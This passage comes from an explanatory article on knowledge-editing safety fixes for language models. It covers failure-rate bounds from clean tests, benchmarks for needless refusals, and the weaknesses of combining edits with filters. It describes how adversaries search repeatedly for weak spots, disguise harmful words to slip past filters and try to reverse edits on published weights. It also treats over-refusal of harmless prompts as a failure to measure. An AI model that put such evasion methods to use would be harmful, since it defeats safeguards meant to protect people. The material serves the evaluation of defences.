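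For text, EVA lowered the MT-Bench score on four of the five models, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. MT-Bench and the study's seven language tasks would hardly detect refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench, which *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) mentions, are better suited to this. XSTest consists of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench measures how often models refuse harmless prompts.

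### What a clean test can certify

Suppose that an editor tests a safety edit on n independent prompts and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 prompts without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.47%. To show the rate is below one in a million, an editor would need about three million prompts without a failure.

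The bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and only if the draws are independent. Suppose an edited model responded safely to every combination of SafeEdit's 540 questions and 48 attack prompts. Counting all 25,920 combinations as independent would give a bound of about 0.01%. But the test includes only 48 attack prompts, so the bound on the share of new attack prompts that work is about 6%. Even the 6% bound assumes the researchers drew the 48 at random from the attacks people will use in future.

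An adversary can also keep trying. By the same equation, at a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who draws 1,000 prompts from the test distribution has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real adversaries succeed more often than random draws would, because they learn from each response and search where the edit is weak. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this can matter. Rerunning the attacks on the edited model gives a more realistic failure rate, but only for those attack methods and settings.

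The same formula applies to harmless requests, where a random sample is much more appropriate because people who ask harmless questions aren't looking for prompts that the model wrongly refuses. An editor who samples real traffic can therefore estimate the rate of needless refusals quite well, as long as the traffic doesn't change.

### One safeguard among several

The strongest practical argument for these edits is speed. EVA took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor for Vicuna-7B, compared with 1.5 hours for LoRA safety fine-tuning, and the edited model runs as fast as before. ZeroUnlearn took about two and a half minutes to delete 10 facts, but more than three hours to delete 1,000. A developer who learns of a harmful falsehood or a new attack could apply an edit the same day and prepare a more thorough fix later.

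A closed-form edit is also easier to inspect than ordinary fine-tuning. The developer knows which keys and values went in, can restore the old matrix, and can calculate how strongly a newly reported attack retrieves the edit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists knowledge editing, steering and monitoring among the ways to turn such research into safety measures.

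An edit can supplement safety training, filters and monitoring. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and an edit misses 10%, together they miss 0.5% if their failures are independent. In the worst case, the edit misses every request that gets past the filter, and the combined rate stays at 5%. Disguising a harmful word to get it past a filter may also change the word's key, so the failures are probably not independent.

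No current method provides the guarantee needed to rely on the edit alone. Nobody can list all the harmful keys that texts can produce, and adding examples until the edit seems to cover them may make the model refuse harmless requests too. A learned gate can leave harmless requests unaffected, but it offers no protection against harmful requests that fail to open it.

Publishing the weights makes the problem harder, because an adversary can then read internal vectors, retrain the model on related facts, or try to reverse the edit, as the previous section described. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can only send prompts, and the developer can limit the number of attempts and watch for repeated ones.
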